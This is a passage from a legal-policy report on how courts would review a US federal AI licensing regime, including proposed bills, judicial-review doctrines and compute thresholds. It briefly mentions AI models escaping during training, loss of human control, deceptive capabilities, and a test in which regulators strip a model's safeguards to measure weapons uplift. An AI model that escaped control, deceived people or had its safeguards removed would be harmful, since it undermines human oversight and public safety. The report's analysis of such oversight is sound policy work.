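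Bolinder worries that agencies will present legal questions as technical ones. When *Loper Bright* went back to the lower courts, government lawyers conceded that judges decide what "necessary and appropriate" means, but argued that the agency decides which measures are in fact necessary and appropriate. In July 2025 a Rhode Island judge ruled against the fishermen in the companion case, partly because those words gave the agency so much discretion. An AI office with a general power to impose necessary conditions could likewise describe its authority over training as a technical finding. To keep the legal and technical questions apart, a court would first ask whether Congress had allowed the office to regulate training at all.

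Free-market groups generally liked *Seven County*. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* criticizes lower courts for having turned a purely procedural duty into a weapon against major projects. But in that case deference protected a permit that the railroad's backers already had. The same deference would protect an AI office's decision to refuse a developer a permit.

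### Defending a denial when the tests disagree

Suppose the Office of Frontier AI, the invented agency from earlier examples, must refuse a permit if its tests show that a model would substantially help an untrained person make a weapon able to kill 1,000 people. The company's auditor asks novices to attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills. Three of 30 succeed without the model, and four of 30 succeed with it. The Office's scientists repeat the test with a copy of the model that they have trained further to remove its safeguards. Twelve of 30 novices succeed with that copy, and the Office refuses the permit.

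The company might first argue that the statute covers the model it wants to sell, not a copy that someone has altered. This is a legal question, and if the judge agrees with the company, the denial is overturned however good the experiment was. Otherwise, the dispute moves to whether the Office's test was a sensible way to measure the danger. The Office has a large advantage there, and it could also cite an older principle, mentioned in the Harvard comment, that gives agencies extra leeway for predictions "at the frontiers of science" in their own field.

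A recent case about e-cigarettes shows how large the advantage can be. The Food and Drug Administration refused to let several companies sell flavored products. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* recounts that an appeals court called the refusals arbitrary because the agency had changed its requirements after companies applied and had not read marketing plans it once described as "critical". The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously in April 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group that had supported the companies, notes in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) that the justices left the lower court to decide only whether ignoring the marketing plans made any difference. The agency had read very similar plans from other companies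 and still refused their applications.

The Office could learn from this case, but its own statute is less favorable to it. *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds that FDA’s Denial of Applications to Market Flavored* (Perry, Wesneski and Chapla, 2025) explains that the tobacco law requires a refusal unless the applicant makes its case, so the applicant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the AI statute in this example, the Office has to show the danger, so the company should get its permit when the evidence is evenly balanced. The drafters' choice of who bears the burden of proof may therefore affect more permits than the strictness of the judge.

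To defend its denial, the Office would need a record that contains:

- the full design and results of its experiment, which the company had a chance to see and criticize
- evidence that outsiders could realistically retrain the model as the Office did, including the cost and skill required
- an answer to the auditor, explaining why a test of the unaltered model misses the danger
- results from the same test on models that already have permits
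- reasons why a permit with conditions would not be enough.

The last item could decide the case. Suppose the company planned to sell access only through an interface that does not let customers retrain the model. The danger the Office identified would then arise only if someone stole the weights or the company published them. If the Office never considered a permit limited to the interface, it made much the same mistake as the car safety agency that never considered airbags. *Responding to Alternatives*, a Michigan Law Review article, describes how the Supreme Court applied this principle in 2020. The Trump administration had ended a program that gave certain immigrants both benefits and protection from deportation, but its reasons concerned only the benefits.

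A court would also probably overturn the denial if the Office's files showed that it had refused the permit partly to protect jobs, or if the Office had given a permit, without explanation, to a rival whose model produced the same score. The Office would be much more likely to win if the company objected only that 30 people is a small group or that other scientists would have designed the trial differently.

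The company also could not win by running a better study after the denial. In his opinion in the e-cigarette case, which Tobacco Control Laws' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC, d/b/a Triton Distribution* quotes, Justice Alito refused to consider a study that came out after the companies had applied, because courts review the record the agency had. For the same reason, the government's lawyers cannot defend a denial in court with a reason that the Office never gave.

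### How long a rule takes

The Office can decide a permit application without notice and comment, but it needs a rule to change a compute threshold or impose a new testing requirement on everyone. Mark and Scher set out the usual timetable for a significant rule. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft before the public sees it and the final text after the comment period. The totals below assume that each review takes the full 90 days.

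| Step | Short comment period | Usual longer period | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First White House review | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Public comment | 30 days | 60 days | 180 days |
| Second White House review | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Total | 210 days | 240 days | 360 days |

The White House can finish its review sooner, but the totals leave out the time needed to draft the proposal, read the comments and write the answers that *State Farm* requires. For a technical rule, this work could easily take longer than the reviews.

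The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires an agency to get clearance before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. An office with only eight license holders might still need clearance, because the regulations under the act treat any reporting requirement in a general rule as reaching ten or more. Mark and Scher say clearance can take up to 208 days, but that figure leaves out the final 60-day White House review in their list of steps, which brings the total to 268 days.

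If the paperwork began only after the rule was finished, the two procedures together would take 478 to 628 days, or about 16 to 21 months. Agencies can often run them at the same time, and a complete overlap would reduce the total to between 268 and 360 days. Neither total includes time for drafting.

AI companies release models much faster than agencies make rules. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 about two months later, on June 9. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26. If the Office had sent a draft rule to the White House on the day Mythos 5 came out, the 210-day timetable would have ended on January 5, 2027, and the 360-day timetable in June. A company that released a model every two months would have released three more by January 5.

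The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a new model does not always need a new rule. A rule that forbids substantial help with biological weapons can apply to models designed after the Office wrote it, while one that names a particular test or number of training operations goes out of date much sooner. The Office could also publish its testing methods as guidance, which needs no comment period but does not bind anyone. Slow rulemaking therefore gives an agency one more reason to write general rules and settle the details one permit at a time.

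### Ways around the ordinary procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", which means the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must state its reasons in the rule. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey which found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice.

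Courts say they read the good-cause exception narrowly, but they have accepted it for security threats. In 2003 the government made a rule, without a comment period, for revoking the certificates of pilots it considered security risks. More than a year had passed since the attacks of September 11, but a federal appeals court approved skipping the comment period because waiting would have left dangerous pilots with their certificates. Another court accepted an emergency rule during a gasoline shortage. But a federal judge struck down the pandemic mask mandate for public transportation partly because the CDC had not shown good cause.

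An AI office would have a good argument for the exception if it discovered that a widely used model could help a novice spread a disease, or if publishing a draft rule would teach criminals how to defeat a safeguard. Its argument would be weaker if it said only that AI moves quickly. That is already well known, so a judge could ask why the office had not started sooner. If speed alone were enough, the exception would cover nearly every rule the office made.

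A second exemption covers military and foreign affairs functions, and Mark and Scher think AI licensing could qualify. As with the major questions doctrine, the national security argument fits exports of model weights much better than sales to American customers. An agency that relied on the exemption for its whole program would risk losing every rule it had made that way.

Congress can remove the uncertainty by writing exemptions into the licensing statute, either explicitly or by setting a deadline too short for the normal procedure. Mark and Scher want it to exempt AI licensing from the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, White House review and paperwork clearance. They consider reckless AI development far more dangerous than hurried rulemaking.

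### The conflict between speed and safeguards

Critics of agency discretion value some of the procedures that Mark and Scher would remove. Notice and comment lets companies see what officials are planning while the plan can still change. It also lets them raise objections that they can rely on if they later sue. The EPA lost in *Ohio* because it had not answered a comment, and a court could not rule against an agency on that ground if the agency never asked for comments. A judge could still demand reasons, but would have only the agency's own account of the problem.

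Comments also partly answer the argument that officials lack the knowledge to regulate AI. A company could warn the Office that its threshold misses reasoning models. Without that warning, the Office might quickly issue a rule that fails to cover the most dangerous models.

Commerce did not have to follow these procedures when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, and its letter took effect the same evening. Supporters of exemptions can argue that a real emergency requires this speed, though critics can reply that Commerce never had to show that the emergency was real.

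The three systems protect different things, so Congress need not keep or drop them together. Paperwork clearance mainly saves businesses from filling in unnecessary forms. A handful of very large AI developers could manage without it, and exempting them would save months while adding little to officials' discretion. White House review gives the president more influence over the rule, so critics worried about political abuse have less reason to defend it. A president could also shorten that review without Congress, because an executive order created it. Notice and comment matters much more to the critics, and its usual 30 to 60 days are the smallest part of the 210 or 240 days. Congress could remove most of the delay and still keep notice and comment, unless the danger required action within days. Several bills include emergency clauses for such cases.

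Arbitrary-and-capricious review may become weaker. Pierce thinks the Supreme Court could make a good case from the text of the Administrative Procedure Act for overruling *State Farm*. In 1935, the Court upheld an agency's action because the agency's lawyers could suggest a plausible reason for it, without requiring the agency to find facts or explain itself. As an appeals court judge, Kavanaugh wrote that the duty to disclose technical data has no basis in the act's text. Pierce hopes the Court will keep *State Farm* because it stops each new president from reversing the last one's policies without evidence.

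This is awkward for conservative critics of licensing, many of whom praised *Loper Bright* for following the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. The same method could remove one of a developer's best defenses against a badly reasoned denial. *State Farm* also constrains deregulation, as it did in the original case. A president who wanted to abolish an AI testing rule would have to explain why the evidence no longer supported it.

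Drafters should also consider that if Congress gave the permit decision to the president personally, a rejected company might not get *State Farm* review. The Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president, and Pierce notes that no statute requires presidents to give reasons for their decisions.

### New companies can challenge old rules

Federal rules no longer become safe from lawsuits a fixed number of years after they are issued. The usual deadline for suing an agency is six years, and many courts used to count from the day the agency issued the rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024), describes how *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) changed this. A truck stop that opened in 2018 joined a lawsuit in 2021 against a 2011 rule on debit card fees,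 and the lower courts said it was too late. The Supreme Court held that the six years begin when the rule first injures the company that is suing.

Suppose the Office issues its threshold rule in 2028. Under the older approach, the deadline for challenging the rule itself would have passed in 2034. After *Corner Post*, a developer founded in 2035 could sue as late as 2041. An older company might also be able to sue if it first trained a model above the threshold in 2035, since the rule may not have injured it before then. Compute usually grows from one model to the next, so the rule could keep applying to more companies that previously had no reason to sue.

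Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent of a "tsunami of lawsuits" from this decision and *Loper Bright* together. Crowell & Moring points out that late challengers can still lose, especially if a court has already upheld the rule. A late complaint that the threshold has become obsolete would also be weak, because judges look at the evidence the agency had when it made the rule. The company would do better to ask the Office for a new rule and sue if the Office refused. A claim that the Office misread its statute does not weaken over time in the same way.

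This exposure to late challenges gives the Office another reason to keep a thorough record, since its lawyers may have to defend a rule long after the people who wrote it have left. Congress could limit the exposure by requiring challenges within, say, 60 days of a rule's publication, as some other statutes do. That would give the Office and existing developers more certainty, but a startup founded later would be bound by a rule it never had a chance to contest.

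## Bills that give the agency broad powers in express words

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published less than three months before *Loper Bright*, would protect an agency from the courts much more than a deadline for lawsuits would. It is a complete licensing statute drafted for Congress, with a paragraph headed "Major Questions Doctrine" and several clauses that would weaken review by judges and by Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and then require federal approval.

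Both bills expressly grant the agency broad powers, as the major questions doctrine requires. But some of their clauses only declare that the agency should have broad power, without actually granting it.

### Tiers, permits and scores in the 2024 model bill

The model bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sort AI systems into four tiers, which Mowshowitz describes in his section-by-section commentary.

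| Tier | Systems covered | Developer's main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No capability likely to pose a major security risk; at first, any system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations | None |
| Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; at first, 10^24 operations or more | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop training if the system scores 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks |
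| High concern | At least one such capability, or abilities at or near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high concern | For the Administration to define within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the Administration has 30 months to write |

A high-concern system needs separate, narrow permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. The hardware permit covers one collection of chips, and the deployment permit covers the final version of a model for a specific set of users. A developer that wants to add "features" missing from its original training permit has to apply again. Mowshowitz could not tell what counted as a feature, and the answer he got from Google's AI model Gemini was that even a new button for clearing the chat history might qualify. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide what the word means unless Congress left the definition to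 the Administration.

Developers of specialized systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Officials would score all other applications. For a training permit, they would consider whether the developer has a theory that predicts how the model's abilities will develop, a fixed computing budget, and protection against the model escaping during training. For deployment, they would look for evidence that the model is "robustly aligned" (that it reliably behaves as intended) and a plan to shut it down if necessary. The bill lists these considerations but lets the Administration set the passing score.

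Mowshowitz calculated that a model with published weights would fail five of the bill's eight deployment considerations, because nobody can trace, update or shut down copies that strangers hold. He concluded that publishing the weights of a high-concern model would have to be illegal. But the bill forbids automatic decisions about open models and requires officials to weigh the benefits of open development, so a blanket ban by the Administration would probably conflict with the bill.

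Panels of three randomly chosen judges would have 60 days to decide each application, with help from private technical evaluators. A rejected company could appeal to a permanent board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to court. A developer that trained a model after a rejection would commit a felony and face 10 to 25 years in prison, whereas one that trained a model without ever applying would commit only a misdemeanor. Mowshowitz disliked that difference because it gives a developer that expects a rejection a reason not to apply.

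### The paragraph headed "Major Questions Doctrine"

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. He objected most to part of section 6, on rulemaking, which he said "attempts to route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts".

In one of the paragraphs he quoted, Congress would declare that it intends to let the Administration reduce major security risks by "any and all of the methods described in this Act". The Administration could "make policy judgments regarding which safety measures are necessary", and courts would have to interpret the statute broadly. The paragraph also encourages the Administration to develop "comparative expertise" in judging AI risks. The wording closely follows a passage in *West Virginia v. EPA*, where the Supreme Court doubted that Congress would assign policy judgments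 to an agency with no comparative expertise in making them.

Mowshowitz hoped the paragraph would make everyone uncomfortable. He thought its purpose was to give the agency as much freedom to act as possible until Congress passed another law, but he doubted that Congress could keep up with AI. He denied that the paragraph abolished the rule of law but conceded that it pushed in that direction.

In court, the paragraph would help the Administration less than either man supposed. If the Administration limited the computation that a permit holder may use, the company would have trouble arguing that Congress never authorized the limit, because the bill lists such limits among the precautions the Administration can require. The sentence about policy judgments helps in such a case by making clear that the Administration decides whether a particular limit is necessary.

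Suppose the Administration limits how much electricity any data center may buy, on the theory that less electricity means fewer dangerous models. The paragraph covers only methods described elsewhere in the act, so it does not authorize this limit if the bill describes no such method. An instruction to interpret the statute broadly might decide a close case about the meaning of "hardware", but it would be a weak basis for controlling the electricity market, especially before a judge who shares Justice Gorsuch's view that general words are not clear authorization.

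### Clauses that would limit review by Congress

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new rule by a joint resolution, which needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. A major rule, such as one that would cost the economy $100 million a year, normally cannot take effect for 60 days. The president can waive this delay in an emergency or for national security.

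The model bill would let the head of the new Administration waive the Congressional Review Act's waiting period and put a rule into force at once if delay would make it harder to contain a major security risk. Chilson counted this among the ways around Congress. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable, because Congress could still cancel the rule and, as he understood it, a court could review the claim of urgency. He may be wrong about court review, because the Act bars judges from reviewing determinations made under it, and the bill would treat the official's finding as such a determination. A company could still challenge the rule itself. The clause would probably be valid, since Congress created the waiting period and can let a different official waive it. The Administration would still have to go through notice and comment, which a separate law requires.

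Chilson's case against the next clause is much stronger. After Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law allows it. Under the model bill, a rule would count as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20 percent.

If the Administration required permits for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and Congress canceled the rule, the Administration could issue a new one with a threshold of 8 × 10^24. The new rule would cover every model the canceled rule covered, and more, but the 20 percent reduction would make it legally different. The Administration could also declare the matter urgent and enforce the new rule immediately. Congress would have to pass a second resolution to cancel it, and if the president vetoed that resolution, an override would require two-thirds of both houses.

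Mowshowitz agreed that Chilson had "a strong point" and wanted the provision removed. He would instead have the agency tell Congress when a rule resembled a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly reject it again. Rejecting it again would still require the president's signature or a veto override.

This clause might well work as its drafters intended. The ban on similar rules comes from an ordinary statute, so Congress can relax it for one agency. The quoted text cites the wrong part of the Congressional Review Act, section 802(b)(2) instead of 801(b)(2), but a judge would probably treat that as a drafting error. The main obstacle is political, since members of Congress would be voting to make it easier for the agency to evade their own objections.

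### The higher standard for judicial review

Another paragraph in Chilson's excerpt applies when the Administration makes a definition or scoring criterion stricter. A court could weaken the new rule or set it aside only with "clear and convincing evidence" either that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the Administration had exceeded its authority. This standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, which requires a party to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

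If the Administration lowered a threshold because its staff misplaced a decimal point, a company could win under ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review by proving the error and showing that the rule depended on it. Under the model bill, the company would also have to prove that canceling the rule was safe, which could require evidence about other companies' models.

Mowshowitz did not like the sound of this provision either, though he noted that it covered only rules that became stricter. He first thought a judge would not take it seriously, and was surprised when Gemini predicted that courts would respect it. He assumed that judges would still strike down a rule that went too far.

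Gemini may have been right about disputes over evidence. Congress wrote the Administrative Procedure Act and can reduce its protections, as it did for export controls. The exception for rules that exceed the Administration's authority is different because it depends mainly on what the statute means. "Clear and convincing" is a standard for proving facts, and judges don't normally hear evidence to decide the best reading of a statute.

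The exception also conflicts with the major questions doctrine, under which the agency loses if its authority is unclear. The model bill would make the company lose in that situation. The Administration could argue that Congress may choose the bill's rule, but *Loper Bright* left open whether Congress can order judges to defer on legal questions. Most judges would probably avoid the problem by deciding the question of authority themselves and applying the higher standard only to disputed facts.

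### Asking judges to repair an unconstitutional statute

Severability clauses are common and keep the rest of a statute in force if a court strikes down part of it. The model bill's clause is unusual. It opens with a finding that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It would keep the remaining provisions in force unless that would be "counterproductive" for reducing major security risks. Instead of striking down a provision and leaving the act ineffective, courts "should amend" it to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution permits.

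Matthew Mittelsteadt, another critic of the bill, read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz admitted that the clause looked bad at first but came to defend it. He argued that the second part is weaker than a normal severability clause because it would let a court strike down more of the act when the remaining pieces would do harm. He also saw nothing wrong with letting judges fix a defective provision in line with what Congress wanted. His example was the 2012 challenge to the Affordable Care Act, in which the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to buy health insurance as a tax. He thought that if the justices had decided it was not a tax, they should have been free to turn it into one.

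Mittelsteadt's complaint is exaggerated, because the clause expressly keeps judges within the Constitution. But the instruction for judges to amend the statute, which is meant to protect the agency from judges who think it has too much power, would probably fail. Courts can choose a narrower reading that the words allow, and they can strike an invalid provision, but writing a new one is the legislature's job. Mowshowitz partly conceded this when he said that the American system does not let judges do so by default.

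The finding about catastrophic harm might have more practical effect. When a company asks a court to suspend a rule during a lawsuit, the judge considers the public interest. Government lawyers could cite the finding as Congress's view of what a suspension would risk, though the judge could still conclude that suspending this particular rule would add little risk.

### Emergency powers

Under the model bill, the president could declare an emergency for up to a year because of a national security risk from AI. Extending it would take an act of Congress. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware and order a general moratorium. It could also take "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the head of the Administration considered necessary to address an imminent major security risk.

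Chilson's excerpt contains a line preserving these emergency powers, but his complaint was about the whole passage. By Mowshowitz's numbering, that line refers to the wrong section. The obvious libertarian objection is that a president could declare an emergency to gain powers that Congress would otherwise refuse. Mowshowitz also dislikes states of emergency, but he asked what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent, existential threat, and whether they expected the president to wait for a new law. He believed the government could already shut down a dangerous AI project in practice, and he would rather have that power written down than have officials use it under another name. The Commerce Department did something close to the latter two years later with export controls.

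The powers named in the bill would satisfy the major questions doctrine. In the tariff case, the government lost because a power to "regulate" imports did not clearly include tariffs. This bill expressly allows the president to order a moratorium. It also expressly allows the seizure of weights, although the owner might be entitled to compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

The catch-all is less reliable, because judges usually read general words at the end of a list as covering only measures similar to those listed. An order to disconnect a computing cluster from the internet would probably qualify, but an order to put a company under government management would be much harder to defend, since it resembles nothing on the list. The catch-all would therefore help in the unforeseen emergency it was written for only if the response were fairly similar to the listed measures.

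The emergency ends after one year unless Congress votes to continue it, which is a significant protection. But a president could end an AI company's lead over its competitors with an emergency that lasted only a few months. The company's best argument in court would be that no real emergency existed, and judges rarely reject a president's judgment on that question.

### The 2025 version

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation*, published on April 30, 2025, contained a revised bill for Congress, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. Permits would depend on independent private audits, giving private evaluators a larger part in the decision than they would have had as advisers to the 2024 panels. The revised bill kept hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers.

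Audits could reduce officials' discretion if passing one entitled a company to its permit, but would do much less if officials could disregard the result. But the Supreme Court approved the private company's role in the telephone fund case partly because the Federal Communications Commission kept the authority to make final decisions, so drafters cannot simply give that authority to auditors.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

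Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, H.R. 10538 in the House, on September 23, 2026. In the announcement from Sanders's office, Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines this in two ways. The first definition covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the U.S. government. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's first definition as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A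 system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, but doesn't beat them at most tasks, would meet the first definition as the summary words it but not as Stan describes it.

The bill would immediately stop work on "advanced" AI, defined in its section-by-section summary, as reported by Stan, as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

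The penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports ten-year bans on individuals working in the industry. The department's secretary would have complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure.

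Most of the bill would survive a major questions challenge. Congress itself would impose the ban and the pause, so no agency would have to infer those powers from vague language. The bill also states plainly that companies need a charter. The department's narrow focus and an advisory board of scientists would make it hard to argue that Congress had chosen an agency without relevant expertise.

The sponsors would have more trouble with the constitutional requirement that a criminal law give people fair notice of what it forbids. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague. A researcher facing 20 years in prison would ask how many tasks make a "broad range", and whether a model has to match an average person or an expert. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill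 would ban.

Part of that dispute depends on how the bill treats early warning signs. Roll Call reports that Casar pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, and under the sponsors' early summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A duty to report and remove a model's ability to deceive is quite different from a crime of having built it, and Reason's objection is strong if the final text creates that crime.

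The condition for ending the pause raises a different problem. Congress may make a legal rule depend on a fact that officials must find, as even Gorsuch accepts, but here the officials control the fact. A president who wanted to stop AI development could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty. One who opposed the pause could staff a small department in a few weeks, issue brief rules and declare the condition met. Companies could sue over the delay, and safety advocates might try to sue over a hasty end to the pause, but a judge would have little guidance on when a department is "fully staffed" or its rules are "clear".

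Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although employees at several leading AI companies endorsed it. After the November elections, Wilkins reported that the bill was gaining support among Democrats, who were preparing to take control of Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it. Some people who fear superintelligence don't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

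### Who decides what counts as advanced AI

The threshold of 10^25 operations is apparently only a starting point. Wilkins reports that the secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI, and that the threshold could change as the technology developed. The definition would determine which companies needed a charter.

*Loper Bright* would not block such a bill, because Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. The Institute for Law & AI's paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this approach with putting the definition in the statute. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge, but Congress can rarely update it quickly. An agency can revise its definition more easily and draw on more technical knowledge.

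The paper gives the example of export controls in the 1990s that defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon became so fast that the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and for several years the controls did little.

The same thing could happen to a fixed compute threshold for AI. Suppose better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After four years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 1.2 × 10^23, one eighty-first of the original amount. A statute that covered only models above 10^25 operations would not cover the new model.

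California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with technological change differently in its early and final versions. An early version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computation to perform as well as a 10^26 model did in 2024, which would have included small but capable models. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models that exceeded both the compute threshold and a training cost of $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, fewer models above any given compute threshold would have cost enough to be covered.

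Biden's Executive Order 14110 combined a general definition, based on dangerous abilities, with a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations that the Commerce Department could replace. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that if a statute used similar wording, the agency's power to set definitions would probably survive *Loper Bright*. A licensing law that requires permits for both training and release may need both kinds of definition, because a developer can estimate its computation before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until at least some of the training is done.

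The paper also describes a less familiar option, defining frontier models by how little anyone knows about them. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical as new if it is not on a list that the EPA keeps. An AI agency could likewise require permits only for kinds of models it had not yet studied, and stop requiring them once it understood the risks. This would make the law less burdensome over time, but the agency would have to decide when it knew enough, and cautious officials might never conclude that they did.

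Even an express power to define a term has limits. The paper describes a hypothetical statute that lets the Commerce Department set and update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of AI achieves the most advanced abilities with little computation. It then switches to a test of abilities. Companies could argue that this expanded licensing far beyond what Congress had in mind, and a judge skeptical of regulation might agree. The department would have a good answer, since a test of abilities is a technical condition on any ordinary reading. Its answer would be stronger if the statute expressly allowed it to change the measure as well as the numerical threshold.

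The Sanders–Casar bill seems to give its secretary at least that much freedom. The legal risk then comes instead from the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy. A court could probably find some guidance in the bill's purpose and in the ordinary meaning of "advanced". But a majority that adopted Gorsuch's stricter test would question why Congress had let a single official draw the most important line in the statute.

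Supporters of the bill also have reason to worry about this power, because a secretary who can lower the threshold can presumably also raise it. A president friendly to the industry could appoint a secretary who raised it to 10^30 operations, and the charter requirement would then apply to almost nobody. The department would have to give a rational explanation, and a court might reject it, but the lawsuit could take years. If Congress wrote 10^25 into the statute as a minimum level of coverage and allowed the secretary only to add models, the law would be much harder to weaken but also more likely to burden harmless models later.

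### Which clauses answer the major questions doctrine

The model bill's answer to the major questions doctrine is its permit section, rather than its paragraph on the doctrine. If Congress deleted that paragraph, developers would still need permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment, but without the permit section the Administration could not require permits, even if the paragraph remained.

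The useful sentence in the paragraph is the one that expressly lets the agency decide which safety measures are necessary. Without it, a company could argue that an unusual permit condition was too important for the agency to choose. The heading and the instruction to interpret the act broadly add little, because a judge looks for the power that Congress granted, whether or not the act says the grant is clear.

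Of the other disputed clauses in the model bill, only the emergency powers address the doctrine. They name a moratorium and the seizure of weights, so they would work for the same reason as the permit section. The clauses on congressional review affect when a rule takes effect and whether the agency can repeat it, not whether Congress authorized it. The severability clause is irrelevant because the doctrine narrows a statute without striking it down. The review standard comes closest to attacking the doctrine, but its exception for rules beyond the Administration's authority still lets a company invoke the doctrine.

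The Sanders–Casar ban, pause and charter requirement all pass the test, as does the secretary's power to change the compute threshold. The secretary's power to replace compute with an entirely different measure is less certain unless the text expressly allows it.

The least helpful clauses in the 2024 bill hurt it politically. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill, said the severability clause was easy for critics to attack. A sponsor could remove that clause's instruction to judges and the heading about major questions while keeping every permit requirement.

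## Bills that narrow the agency's choices

Other bills would keep some federal power over frontier models but leave officials less to decide. In one, Congress sets the compute threshold and must approve any change. In another, private organizations judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough. Some proposals mainly let the government step in when a model becomes dangerous.

None of these proposals is law as of December 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned their draft Great American AI Act into a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House sent it to two committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026),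 listed no further action in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Who decides which models the law covers | Who judges safety | When the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress | The Energy Department, without a passing score | When the developer refuses to cooperate |
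| FRONTIER Act | Congress, though officials may narrow the coverage | Private verifiers | When it presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Lieu–Moran shutdown bill | A federal cybersecurity agency | The Department of Homeland Security, in an emergency | In certain emergencies, such as loss of control |
| Senate draft | Still under negotiation | Still under negotiation | When the government judges it unsafe |

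### Congress sets the threshold and must approve changes

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would apply to AI systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations. According to the bill-summary site Congress Docket, the secretary of energy could change this definition only with Congress's approval. Developers of these systems would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and provide the materials it needs, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

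The department would test for dangers such as loss of human control, and the developer would get a formal report. But the bill sets no passing score and does not let the department block a model because of a bad result, so a developer that cooperated with the tests could still sell a model that did badly. The duty to take part begins when a developer takes steps to start a training run, so a company could not avoid it just by keeping the model in-house.

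This design answers much of the accountability objection. Congress would decide which models the law covers and postpone the harder question of how safe they must be. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. Congress would have to pass another law to enact any of these recommendations.

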